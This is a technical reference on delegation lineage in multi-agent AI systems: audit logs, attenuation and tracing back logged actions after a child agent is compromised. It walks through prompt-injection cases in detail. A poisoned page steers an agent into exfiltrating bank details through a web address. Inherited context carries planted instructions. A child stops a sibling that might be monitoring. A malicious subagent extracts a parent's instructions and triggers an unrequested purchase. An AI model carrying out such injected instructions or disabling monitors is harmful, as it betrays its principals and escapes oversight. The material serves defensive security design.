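# Delegation lineage and compromised child agents: what audit records show, and how suspect branches are suspended and re-authorised

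## How agents create other agents, and what is recorded

Delegation lineage is the record of which AI agent passed authority to which other agent, going back to the person or service that gave the first permission. The record matters because AI agents now start other agents, set each one a task and lend it some of their own permissions. If an attacker takes control of one agent, the operator has to work out which related agents to distrust. The operator can then withdraw those agents' authority permanently (revocation) or temporarily (suspension), and later decide which agents may act again (re-authorisation).

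### Agents, tools and context

An agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as input. A tool is anything the harness lets the model operate, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service.

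The model's context is the text it works from at a given step, usually including standing instructions, the user's request, the results of earlier actions and some stored notes. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026), a security study of agents that create agents, describes how the software assembles this text before each call to the model. The context mixes instructions with material to be read, and models do not reliably tell the two apart.

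Prompt injection exploits that weakness. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, and the agent carries them out as if they came from its user. The attacker whom Cai and colleagues consider has no access to the agent's configuration or servers, and needs only to place text in a channel the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In what follows, a compromised agent is one steered by someone other than its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it should be acting.

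### Why an agent creates another one

Agents most often create other agents to save space in their own context, which a long search can fill with material that nobody will need again. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, recommends handing such a side task to a separate agent, which works in its own context and returns only a summary. A developer can also give the new agent fewer tools, so that a reviewer can read code but not change it, or run it on a cheaper model.

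Speed is the other big attraction, since several agents can work at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on one mathematical problem, according to the Understanding AI newsletter article *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Most teams don't need that many. The article reports that in Anthropic's tests, the largest gain came from increasing the number of agents from one to ten. A hundred agents were far ahead after two hours, but teams of ten or thirty caught up when they had more time.

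Reid and colleagues consulted representatives of online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups about their practice in mid-2026, and found that companies rarely connected their agents to each other by design. Coding tools were the exception, and the practice is well established there. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents widely support this.

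### What a parent hands over

An agent that creates another agent or delegates to it is the parent, and the other agent is its child. Any agent reached through further delegation from the child is a descendant. Creating a child is often called spawning. Cai and colleagues define spawning as a change to a graph in which the system adds a new agent, draws an arrow to it from the parent, and sets the child's role, its capabilities, how much of the parent's memory it receives and how long it exists.

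In practice the handover has four parts.

A parent agent gives its child a task as text. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, the parent's model writes this text, and an ordinary child gets nothing else from the parent's conversation. The child can start work without a person seeing the text.

The context a child receives varies more. A child in the same kit starts without the parent's conversation history but loads the project's standing instructions. Claude Code now also offers forked children, which reuse the parent conversation's prompt. Other frameworks copy far more, and inherited context can pass a planted instruction to the child.

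Child agents often inherit their parent's tools by default. An Anthropic child agent gets all of its parent's tools if its developer lists none. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the manual page for the coding agent Codex, describes how children also inherit the parent's sandbox, which limits what the agent's programs can access. Codex also reapplies any approval settings that the user changed during the session, even if the child's own configuration file sets different ones. If the user has switched off approval requests for the parent, they are therefore off for its children too. By default, a Codex child cannot create children of its own, and at most six agent threads can be open at once.

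The fourth part is a credential, a digital proof, such as a token or certificate, that its holder may perform certain actions. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that work across organisations, sets out how a child would get one:

1. The parent asks a trusted component, the kernel, for a child credential and lists the permissions it wants the child to have.
2. The kernel follows the parent's own chain of credentials back to its root, to confirm that the parent is genuine.
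3. It checks that the requested permissions lie within the parent's, or in symbols that S_child ⊆ S_parent, and that the chain of delegations is not too long.
4. It generates a new key pair for the child.
5. The registry at the root of the scheme issues the credential, with an expiry no later than the parent's, and the system records the link from parent to child.

The subset rule in step 3 is called attenuation, and it means a child's permissions may be narrower than its parent's but never wider. *L3M* (2026), a design for running agents that extend themselves, applies the same rule to resources. A parent lends its child part of its own computing budget, and the system rejects any loan larger than what the parent has left. A human makes the grant at the top of the chain, and no agent can alter it.

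These are sensible checks, and they all concern how much authority the child receives. None of the five steps involves reading the task.

### An example

Delegation means passing a limited part of one party's authority to an agent, which may in turn pass on part of what it receives. A parent can delegate to an agent it creates or to one that is already running. The example below, used throughout this reference, includes both cases.

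A purchasing manager asks a coordinating agent, R, to find out which suppliers have changed their prices and to correct the bills awaiting payment. R delegates web research to A and billing to B. Both need the supplier database, so both delegate queries to C, a shared database worker. C delegates letters to suppliers to D, a mail agent that another company runs. A also creates two helpers, E and F.

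```
user -> R
R    -> A (web research)     R -> B (billing)
A    -> C (database worker)  B -> C
C    -> D (mail agent, another company)
A    -> E (helper)           A -> F (helper)
```

The order of events matters:

- 10:02: A creates E.
- 10:03: A delegates to C.
- 10:05: A reads a poisoned web page, and the instructions hidden there take effect.
- 10:07: A creates F.

After 10:05 C goes on receiving messages from A, under the delegation of 10:03.

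The diagram is a delegation graph, with agents as points and delegations as arrows. It would be a tree if every agent had a single parent, which Cai and colleagues assume in their model. C has two parents, so the graph is a more general directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which branches can merge but the arrows never lead back to where they started. A branch is an agent and all its descendants, so C and D belong to both A's branch and B's. D's lineage runs back to the user by two routes, through A and through B.

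D is also awkward because its deployer, the organisation that runs an agent and holds its signing key, is a different company. The purchasing manager's employer cannot simply look inside D or switch it off.

### Two log entries

Systems keep two main sorts of record. An audit log lists who did what to which resource, and when. A trace links events by cause, so an engineer can follow a request from one step to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a sample entry that combines the two, with fields for the time, the calling agent, the agent it called, the step that led to the call, the permissions in use and the outcome.

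Commercial tools already produce similar records. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* describes traces that nest a child agent's model requests and tool calls under the parent's step, so the whole chain of delegation forms one trace. These traces rely on OpenTelemetry, an open standard whose draft *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include a record type for the creation of an agent.

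In the example, the entries for A's two helpers might look like this:

| Field | Entry for E | Entry for F |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Create agent | Create agent |
| Time | 10:02 | 10:07 |
| Parent | A | A |
| Child | E | F |
| Lineage | user → R → A → E | user → R → A → F |
| Scope (permissions) | Read web pages; read and write project notes | Read web pages; read and write project notes |
| Approval | Automatic, under the project's rules | Automatic, under the project's rules |
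| Outcome | Success | Success |

Both entries are valid. A had permission to create helpers, each helper's scope lay within A's own, and the approval rule covered both requests. The entries differ only in the child's name and the time. The time helps an investigator who already knows what happened at 10:05, but they must learn that from another source, since neither entry records the web page.

Suppose that A asked E to list the current prices at four suppliers. F might have been asked to do the same for three more suppliers. Or the poisoned page might have led A to tell F to copy the suppliers' bank details from the project notes into a web address and open it, which would send the details to the site's owner. F would need only its ordinary permissions to read the notes and web pages, and its log entry would be identical in both cases.

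An enforcement point, which is software outside the model that every protected action must go through and that can refuse it, would not necessarily help either. In the version Cai and colleagues propose, a registry stores the tools and operations each child may use, and the enforcement point checks every call against that list. It would refuse if F tried to make a payment, but it would allow F to open a web page, because that operation is on F's list.

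Operators can also log the task given to a child agent, but this is often not the default. Anthropic's traces normally include structural facts such as tool names and durations, but not what the agent reads and writes. Anthropic's monitoring manual describes a setting that adds each tool's inputs but truncates values over 512 characters, so the end of a long task description could be missing. Another setting stores complete requests and responses. Anthropic advises customers to leave these content settings off unless they have cleared their logging system to hold such data. This is reasonable, because the logs would also contain any bank details in the recorded content.

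In the approval field, "approved" may mean that a person looked at that particular request, or only that it matched a rule somebody wrote months earlier. According to the same manual, Claude Code records whether each permission decision came from a configuration setting, a hook (a script that runs automatically at set points) or a choice by the user. The helpers in the example got their approval from a rule.

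### Three questions

The two entries show who created each agent, but not what A created it to do. Even complete and accurate entries would leave this gap, because a compromised parent creates a child by the same valid steps as a healthy one. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly makes a similar criticism of the shared accounts under which many programs run: "Service accounts identify a workload, not an intent." Its author is developing a protocol to fill part of the gap. Cryptographic signatures do not close the gap. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which proposes signed records of ancestry and output, states that its scheme does not judge whether the output is safe.

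It helps to keep three questions apart:

1. Who created this agent?
2. What did its permissions allow?
3. Towards what end is it acting?

Lineage records can help show who created an agent, provided that they are complete and nobody has forged them. Completeness is hard to achieve. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that ordinary logs can record every action correctly and still not show which actions belonged to the same delegation.

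Credentials and the enforcement point's list help show what the permissions allowed. Reid and colleagues call this authorisation and distinguish it from attribution, which is finding out whose actions caused an outcome. A properly authorised agent can still cause harm.

To determine an agent's goal, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the task text, the messages the agent received and what it did next. In this reference, a malicious child is an agent that works towards a harmful goal, whether because its parent instructed it to, its context was contaminated from the start or an attacker reached it later. The term does not imply that the agent is conscious or bears ill will.

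C's case shows why the answers can differ. A delegated to C at 10:03, two minutes before A read the poisoned page, so both the delegation and its scope were sound. But A's later messages arrive under the same delegation, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to assume that upstream requests have proper authority. If C acts on a planted instruction at 10:10 and passes it to D, D receives a properly authorised request from a legitimate parent. C's lineage entry stays the same even though its purpose has changed since 10:03.

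## How a compromised parent affects its children

A child agent can become malicious in three ways. Its parent may give it a harmful task, it may inherit context that already contains an attacker's instruction, or it may read something later that compromises it. Only the first two start with the parent. Operators therefore can't assume that a malicious child's parent is the source of the problem, or that a compromised parent has compromised all its children.

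### The three routes in the example

A created F after reading the poisoned page, and could simply tell it to send out the suppliers' bank details. F would not need to be tricked further, since it would only be doing the job it was given. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a feature that lets a second model approve actions in place of the user, explains why a child agent would find such a task hard to question. The parent's instruction sits where the user's message would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while it is still clear that an agent, not the user, chose it.

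A child that inherits its parent's context can receive a planted instruction even when its task is harmless. A asks F for three suppliers' prices, as an honest parent would, but the software copies A's conversation, including the planted instruction, into F's context. Anyone who reviewed only the task text would approve the task.

A child can be compromised after it is created, independently of its parent. A created E at 10:02, before the attack, so E's task and starting context were clean. But E is also looking up supplier prices and may open the same poisoned page as A. The records would then show a compromised parent with a compromised child, although neither had affected the other. Anthropic runs a second check when a child returns its results, because a child that was harmless at delegation may have read an injected instruction since.

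| Route | Where to look for evidence | Could it affect E? | Could it affect F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task | Messages from A | Yes, if A sends E a message after 10:05 | Yes, from the start |
| Inherited context | The context the child received at creation | No | Yes, if the software copied A's context |
| Later compromise | Everything the child has read | Yes | Yes |

Shared files make these distinctions less clear. A and E can both use the project notes, so A could copy the planted instruction into them at 10:06 and E could read it at 10:08. E would read it as ordinary input, but A would still be the source. A creation time before 10:05 is therefore good evidence only that E started clean, since E could have been compromised later.

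### How copying spreads an instruction

The May 2026 study by Cai and colleagues deals mainly with inheritance. Their model has a main agent at the root, and every other agent has a role, such as planning or retrieval, that determines which tools and services it may use. Each agent also has capabilities that govern its interactions, such as creating, stopping or delegating to a child, or talking directly to the user.

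Some children are session-based, meaning that they keep up a continuing conversation with a user or parent. Others are task-oriented: they do one job, return the result and keep nothing for the next job. The model also gives every child one of three memory modes, each with a limit on what the child may receive:

```
full copy:     memory(child) ⊆ memory(parent)
partial copy:  memory(child) ⊆ the part the parent selects
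no copy:       memory(child) = ∅
```

A framework breaks this rule if it copies everything to the child regardless of the mode. Cai and colleagues found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, did this for session-based children, which received the parent's chat history and tool settings and could fall back on the parent's login details.

Suppose an attacker has placed an instruction, ε, in the parent's memory. Under full copying, the child's memory is identical to the parent's, so it also contains ε. If the child creates its own child the same way, that agent's memory contains ε too, and so on down the branch. A single injection into the main agent can therefore reach every descendant in the network.

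This result applies only to agents created after the injection, because ε is copied to a child only when the child is created. In the example, the poisoned page entered A's memory at 10:05. F and any helpers it created would inherit the instruction. E would not, and neither would B, which is not a descendant of A. The model does not cover C, which has two parents.

They also describe the result as a worst case. A task-oriented child starts from a prepared prompt and inherits ε only if that prompt includes the contaminated part of the parent's memory. The proof covers only where the text ends up, and an agent might not follow an instruction in its context.

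### Why cleaning the parent is not enough

Suppose the operator discovers the planted instruction at 10:20 and deletes it from A's memory. A and F do not share a memory, so F still has the copy it received at 10:07 and may go on acting on it. For the same reason, if the user tells A at 10:20 to stop opening unfamiliar websites, F will not receive that correction.

Copying less memory does not solve this problem, because whatever the child did receive stays as it was. The contamination can also spread after the parent is clean. If F creates a helper at 10:25, the helper inherits F's memory, even though A is clean by then. Cai and colleagues suggest a shared log through which a parent could withdraw contaminated memory from its children, which is relevant to deciding which agents may act again.

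This part of the study is based on reasoning about how the software works. The experiments tested related weaknesses, but none involved contaminating a parent, cleaning it and then checking whether the child misbehaved.

### What the demonstrations showed

Cai and colleagues ran OpenClaw in an isolated container with mostly default settings, but enabled command-line access. They reported the problems to the affected developers before publishing.

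To test inheritance, the researchers gave the main agent a rule that whenever a message contained a certain keyword, it should read a particular file and report its contents. They then created a child from it to tell jokes about history, without telling the child about the file. When they sent the child the keyword, it read the file and reported the contents, including text they had added after creating the child. The rule was harmless and the researchers had entered it openly, but the software copied it regardless of its purpose and would have copied an attacker's rule in the same way.

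Another test involved an outdated check. The main agent read a shared file that described a resource as safe, and recorded that it had verified this. A child meanwhile changed the file to say that the resource was compromised. Neither agent learned what the other had done, so the record of a successful check remained. In this test the child was compromised and the parent was misled. The test confirms that the agents' views can diverge unnoticed, which the argument about cleaning relies on, but it does not demonstrate a child remaining contaminated after its parent has been cleaned.

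The researchers also showed that one child could stop another. They had one child report the price of bitcoin every half hour and its sibling update the price every ten seconds. When they asked the first child to stop its sibling, it did so in the middle of the sibling's task, without the parent's approval. An attacker might use the same weakness to remove a child that was monitoring the others. In another test, a child with an unrelated assignment ran a disguised program and set it to restart at every login, and the framework didn't intervene at any step.

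Repeating the tests with models from five other vendors (MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI) produced the same behaviour each time. Cai and colleagues conclude that the framework is at fault and that changing the model would bring no real improvement. This is convincing for copying, because the software copies the context before the child's model can intervene. It is less convincing for the test with the siblings, where the model had to comply with the request and a different one might refuse.

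Cai and colleagues show what can happen, but they do not report how many attempts they made or what share succeeded, so an operator cannot use the results to estimate how likely F is to act on an inherited instruction. Rates do exist for injection attacks on agents in general. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, a test with 272,000 attacks, which succeeded against all 13 leading models at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Inherited instructions might succeed more or less often than that, and nobody in this literature seems to have measured it.

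### Two other frameworks, and a newer OpenClaw

The same study compares OpenClaw with two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero. Neither has session-based children, so one child cannot stop another by the route seen in OpenClaw. Their children start from a prompt written for their role, without a full copy of the parent's context. An injected instruction can still reach a child, but only if the parent includes it.

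A correction to the parent does not reach a child that is already working, and neither Hermes nor Agent Zero strictly limits each role to its own tools. Attacks on those tools are harder than in OpenClaw, partly because Hermes asks the user to confirm commands that contain certain keywords. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results more to missing features than to deliberate security design. If that's right, Hermes and Agent Zero could lose the advantage as they add features.

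OpenClaw has changed since the version in the study. According to its *Sub-agent tool reference*, as of September 2026, an ordinary child now starts with a clean conversation unless its parent asks for a copy. A child attached to a chat thread still gets a copy by default. According to the same manual, a child at the end of a branch cannot use the tool for cancelling tasks to cancel another session's work, which prevents the sibling attack through that tool.

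A child that starts with a clean conversation can still be compromised, because it loads startup files from its workspace, and an attacker could have altered them. The software now reports which mode it actually used when it created the child, which is useful to log. The entries for E and F in the example do not show whether either helper received A's conversation, and an investigator would especially want to know this about F.

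### A fixed registry and selective memory

Cai and colleagues propose two preventive measures. The first is the registry of permitted tools and operations that the enforcement point consults. A parent registers each child when creating it, and the child's role determines the entry's contents. Nobody can change the entry afterwards, so nothing the child reads later can widen its access. The parent also can't register a permission it does not hold. The second measure limits permission to stop an agent to the holder's own children. A request to stop a sibling goes to their common parent for approval.

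The registry would have prevented the disguised program from running, since a child with an unrelated role would have had no access to the command line. It offers less protection when the parent is compromised. The parent assigns the role, so A could give F the broadest role that A's own permissions allow. And if F requested approval to stop E, the request would go to A.

The other measure is to copy only the memory that a child's role requires. The software would label each segment of the parent's memory, for example as public, task-specific, or privileged, and give a child only the segments that its role was cleared to see. In the keyword test, the rule belonged to the main agent's own task, so this filter would have kept it from the child that told jokes.

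This depends on correct labels, and the authors leave label assignment to future work. Even without labelling mistakes, the filter could fail, because these labels rank information by how secret it is. A supplier's web page is public, so its text would naturally be labelled "public", and every role may receive public text. The filter would then pass the poisoned page to F because nothing in it was confidential. To stop the instruction, the software would also need to record how trustworthy each segment's source is. Even then, a contaminated segment could count as trusted if A had summarised the page in its own words and the software labelled the summary as A's work.

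Neither measure deals with a harmful task. The filter acts on copied memory, and A writes the task afresh. Cai and colleagues explain how their measures would have blocked the demonstrations, but give no test results for either.

### What attenuation does for F

Attenuation is the most common answer to all this. Keeping a child's permissions within its parent's does not make the child honest, but it limits what a dishonest child can do. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposed security model for chains of delegation, expresses the limit as an intersection of the scopes along the chain. For F, this means:

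```
permissions(F) ⊆ scope(user → R) ∩ scope(R → A) ∩ scope(A → F)
```

F can do only what all three delegations allow. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, stresses that this limit applies to a compromised agent as much as to a healthy one. Injected text cannot enlarge the intersection of the delegations. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent could damage never grows from one delegation to the next. The proof requires narrowing scopes and a running damage budget, which each child inherits minus what its parent has already used.

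Since F's scope covers only web pages and the project notes, the limit sorts its possible actions like this:

| What F tries to do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a bill | Refused | F has no permission to make payments |
| Create a child that can pay bills | Refused | F cannot pass on a permission it lacks |
| List three suppliers' prices | Allowed | F may read web pages |
| Write false prices in the project notes | Allowed | F may write notes |
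| Send out bank details inside a web address | Allowed | F may read notes and open web pages |

The refusals are valuable because, if F had inherited payment rights from elsewhere in the system, the same planted instruction could have emptied an account. But F's legitimate permissions covered both the false prices and the stolen bank details. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agent systems, describes the general problem that a system's permissions may formally authorise an action that violates what the organisation intended.

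F's permissions were arguably too broad, since it needed only a list of suppliers and perhaps no access to bank details, but someone has to choose the narrower scope. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks every data transfer against the agent's purpose, the type of data, the operation and the destination. A child in this system must have less room for further delegation than its parent, but it may keep all of its parent's data types, operations and destinations. The attenuation rule sets a maximum, and a compromised parent has no reason to request less for its child.

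The user or the deployer therefore has to set the narrower scope, and errors there can let attacks succeed. When Tran-Truong and colleagues gave the first agent in the chain only the permissions its task needed, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one external destination, of the sort someone might include for convenience, 30 of the 45 succeeded.

If the deployer correctly allows F to open only the three suppliers' websites, F can no longer send bank details to any other site. It could still send them to one of the three, which would matter if the attacker controlled the site with the poisoned page.

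Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this gap is unavoidable for any system that ignores content. Two messages to the same permitted destination can have the same sender, purpose, operation and declared data type, even though one contains an ordinary query and the other a secret. A monitor that checks only these features must treat both messages alike, so if it allows the query it also allows the secret, and anyone who can observe the destination can then read the secret.

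The experiments are consistent with the proof. In a test with five kinds of office workflow, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the system and in 9 of 45 with it. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent was supposed to post a comment that outsiders could see. In a related test, a monitor that inspected content stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

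### Combinations and single actions

The theft of the bank details takes two permitted steps, reading the notes and opening the web address. Tallam lists this among the main threats to working agents, since a check on each step alone will find nothing wrong. Muruaga adds rules against dangerous combinations of steps. For instance, an agent that has read confidential data may not send anything outside the organisation for the rest of the session.

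This worked very well against one type of attack, data theft, where the success rate in a standard set of 544 attempts fell from 100% to zero. Removing a single rule raised the rate to 39.9%, so the list of combinations has to be close to complete. Agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, by 13.9 percentage points under strict enforcement and by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

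Such rules would be hard to apply to F. In its legitimate work, F reads the notes to see which suppliers to check and then opens web pages. The theft follows the same sequence, so a rule against it would stop F from working. The system might also class opening a web page as reading, and so fail to detect that the address carried data out. Muruaga ran into this problem in another benchmark, where 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the software had classed tools for sending data out as tools for ordinary writing.

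Rules about combinations of actions cannot stop a single action that is harmful on its own, such as writing false prices in the notes. Muruaga tested 510 attacks that aimed at direct harm, and 60.4% succeeded with the full set of rules in force. Each of these was a single action within the agent's scope.

Muruaga's system can also check actions against a purpose the user declared at the start. In a test that forced the model to attempt the attacker's action, this check and the others together let through only 18 of 609 attacks. Fourteen of those 18 attacks used the same type of action as the user's legitimate task. F's case looks similar, since both the honest and malicious versions of F read notes, open web pages and write down prices.

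Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each delegation and checking again at every privileged action that the agent's principal has sanctioned the request. The repeated check is sensible, particularly for C, whose delegation predates the attack. But if the system treats A's instruction as F's authorisation, A will confirm the harmful task it wrote. The system would therefore need to check with the user or against something the user approved before 10:05.

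### Influence from child to parent

A child can also influence its parent, because the parent reads what the child sends back. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in late 2025 with an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A financial assistant delegated a request for market news to a malicious research assistant running as a separate service. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent the financial assistant further messages in the same conversation.

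In one demonstration, these messages looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, the details of its tools and its earlier conversation with the user. In another, the messages led it to buy ten shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary user would have seen only the news summary, although the financial assistant's activity log recorded the intermediate steps. Unit 42 has not observed the attack outside its own tests, and considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

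Attenuation would not have prevented the purchase. In *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Kolhe (2026) uses the case to argue for narrower permissions and says the research assistant inherited access to the share-buying tool. But according to Unit 42's original report, the financial assistant made the purchase with its own tool. The research assistant did not need permission to trade, because it could persuade a parent that had it.

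D is in a similar position in the purchasing example. It belongs to another company and has no access to the supplier database, but it works for an agent that does. If D asked C to confirm a supplier's account number before sending a letter, C could look up the number and reply without exceeding its permissions.

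## Matching logged actions to the delegation behind them

Suppose the operator learns that an attacker controls A, and wants to list everything the agents have done under A's authority. The log records each of C's database queries, but C also works for B. If the entries give only C's name, the query and the time, the operator cannot tell which queries C ran for A.

Many companies' records are worse than this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations in a survey commissioned by the security vendor Aembit could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% of organisations run agents under shared or generic accounts and 31% let agents act under a human user's identity, which helps explain the figure. If C logs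 in as the purchasing manager, the database log will record C's queries under the manager's name.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for cases where the login is valid and the program is known, but no trail leads back to a task that a person authorised. It cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments.

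Giving each agent its own account would distinguish C's actions from the manager's, but not C's work for A from its work for B. Mishra and Sharad (2026), researchers at the log-analysis company Splunk, explain why in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*.

### Two graphs and a hidden relation

The model starts with a set of events, E. An event is one logged action, such as reading a file, with its actor, resource, outcome and time. A causal graph has an arrow from each event to those it triggered.

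The model also has a set of delegations, D, each of which can outlast any single run of the agent. An authority graph links them, with an arrow from d to d′ if an agent created d′ under d.

The relation R_auth connects the two graphs. It contains the pair (d, e) if event e took place under delegation d:

```
R_auth ⊆ D × E
```

Ordinary logs record the events, and tracing records some of the causal links between them. Neither records R_auth, which the operator needs at 10:20.

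The points in the authority graph are delegations, not agents, and this makes C easier to handle. C has two parents, but each of the delegations to C has only one:

```
d0  user -> R
d1  R -> A   under d0        d2  R -> B   under d0
d3  A -> C   under d1        d4  B -> C   under d2
d5  A -> E   under d1
d6  A -> F   under d1
d7  C -> D   under d3        d8  C -> D   under d4
```

The single arrow from C to D has become two delegations, because C needs letters sent for both A's work and B's.

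### Six events with two explanations

Mishra and Sharad describe one agent working under two delegations at the same time, here called X and Y, to show that R_auth cannot be recovered from ordinary records. The agent produces six events in two traces. The last two columns below give two ways to divide the events between the delegations.

| Event | Trace | By trace | Another division |
|---|---|---|---|
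| 1. Read file r1 in Drive | T_A | X | Y |
| 2. Read message r2 in Slack | T_B | Y | Y |
| 3. Read file r3 in Drive | T_A | X | X |
| 4. Read page r4 in Confluence | T_B | Y | X |
| 5. Post message r5 in Slack | T_B | Y | Y |
| 6. Write file r6 in Drive | T_A | X | X |

Both divisions fit the log, but the difference could matter a great deal. If r1 is a list of salaries, the division by trace implies that the agent posted to Slack under a delegation it never used to access the list, while the other division implies that it read the salaries and posted to Slack under the same delegation.

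The paper's own second division is by tool and assigns every Drive event to X. But the Drive events are exactly the events in trace T_A, so the paper's two divisions are identical and do not demonstrate any ambiguity. This mistake does not affect the formal proof, which works with any two divisions that differ, such as those in the table.

The proof treats logging as a function, F, that takes the full situation and returns only what the log contains:

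```
F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)
```

R_causal stands for the causal arrows and attr for the recorded details of each event. In any log with at least two events, the events can be divided between two delegations, X and Y, in more than one way. Assigning a set of events S, neither empty nor the whole log, to X and the rest to Y gives one version of R_auth. Doing the same with a different set, S′, gives another. F returns the same log for both because its output does not include R_auth, so nobody can recover the true version from the log. With six events and two delegations, 2⁶ − 2 = 62 divisions give each delegation at least one event, and all 62 are consistent with the log.

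The proof is short because it assumes that the recorded details don't show which delegation an event belongs to. In practice, an investigator often knows a bit more. If X gave no access to Slack, for example, then events 2 and 5 must belong to Y. The theorem therefore shows that such logs cannot guarantee the right answer, but not how often a sensible guess would be wrong.

### Why traces and sessions do not fill the gap

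An obvious guess is that actions in the same trace belong to the same delegation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes a similar assumption in its sample log entry, which uses the calling step's identifier to follow chains of delegation.

Tracing standards have a different purpose. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* defines a trace as the set of events that a single logical operation triggers. Each step in the trace, called a span, can reference a parent span. W3C's *Trace Context*, the web standard for passing trace identifiers between services, says the "only purpose of these fields is to enable trace correlation."

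One delegation can produce several traces. If a request arrives without a trace identifier, the receiving service creates a new one. W3C also allows services to restart a trace, as D's company might well do for requests from outside. OpenTelemetry lets slow background work have its own trace, linked to the request that started it. Parallel calls and retries can add more traces under the same permission.

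The opposite problem occurs when tracing works perfectly. In the example, the purchasing manager's request set off all the work, so A's and B's actions could sit in one trace. An engineer could still separate them by following the parent links if C handles each request on its own. But C might save time by combining a price lookup for A with an account lookup for B in a single database query, which would then serve two delegations. OpenTelemetry can link one span to several initiating spans, but Mishra and Sharad's event format has room for only one delegation identifier. To record both delegations, C would have to run two queries, or the system would have to write two records for the combined query.

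Session identifiers have similar weaknesses, of which Mishra and Sharad list three:

- Agents that run in different software have different sessions, so A's work and C's would not match.
- Retries can start new sessions. If F crashes and restarts, its delegation now covers two.
- A session identifier is just a label. F's label does not show that F's authority came from A.

The April 2026 draft of OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents has fields for the agent and the conversation, but none for a delegation or the person who authorised it. OpenTelemetry has since moved the draft to another repository, so newer versions may differ. Engineers could attach a delegation identifier to every request themselves using OpenTelemetry's baggage mechanism, which carries named values from one service to the next. They would still need to decide who may issue identifiers and how a child's identifier relates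 to its parent's. A missing identifier would also be ambiguous, since the action might have involved no delegation or some component might have dropped the identifier.

### Four requirements and a gateway

Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if an investigator can recover every event under a delegation, including events under its descendants, without guessing from timing. They derive four requirements:

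1. Every event carries a lasting delegation identifier.
2. The records keep authority separate from causality, so one delegation may span many traces and one trace may contain many delegations.
3. The records link each delegation to those created under it, so that an investigator can query a whole branch.
4. Different tools' records use the same basic vocabulary for actions and resources. At minimum, the verbs are read, write, share and invoke.

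*SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agent systems, similarly requires every trace entry to record who requested the action, which agents planned and executed it, and under whose authority.

To meet the requirements, Mishra and Sharad put a gateway between the agents and their tools. Suppose F opens a web page at 10:09. The gateway then does the following:

1. It intercepts the call and notes the tool, the operation and the target.
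2. It attaches the delegation identifier d6, the user's identity and a link to the parent delegation, d1.
3. It translates the tool's own name for the operation into the shared vocabulary, using fixed rules. Here "get page" becomes "read".
4. It writes the record. If it could not establish the delegation, it marks the event as unbound instead of leaving the field empty.

The gateway issues or checks the identifiers itself, because a compromised agent could otherwise label its actions with identifiers that are not its own. The gateway does not inspect prompts or content and, unlike an enforcement point, does not block anything.

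If F's call stole the bank details, the record would still show a successful read. The event format has an optional field for the web address that carried the details out, but operators may redact it, so an otherwise correct record could lack the best evidence of the theft.

### Querying A's branch

With these records, the operator can finally ask for everything done under A's delegation and its descendants:

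```
branch = {d1} ∪ Descendants(d1) = {d1, d3, d5, d6, d7}
result = all events whose delegation_id is in branch
```

Here is how the query would sort some events from the example:

| Time | Agent | Action | Delegation | In the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | C | Reads supplier prices | d3 | Yes |
| 10:04 | C | Reads unpaid bills | d4 | No |
| 10:05 | A | Reads the poisoned page | d1 | Yes |
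| 10:08 | E | Reads the project notes | d5 | Yes |
| 10:09 | F | Opens a web page | d6 | Yes |
| 10:10 | C | Asks D to send a letter | d3 | Yes |
| 10:11 | C | Asks D to send a letter | d4 | No |

This is a big improvement because it separates C's work for B from C's work for A. The query needs the links between delegations, though, and the parent identifier is optional in the event format. If the children reused A's identifier, the query would still find their actions, but the operator would have to separate the agents by name.

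C is also difficult for the gateway because it legitimately holds both d3 and d4, and a call to the database looks the same under either. Unless something else ties the call to A's or B's request, the gateway has to rely on C to state which delegation it is using. A compromised C could then file its work for A under d4. One of Mishra and Sharad's checks raises an alarm if the same identifier appears with several users, but it would not be triggered here because both of C's delegations lead back to the purchasing manager.

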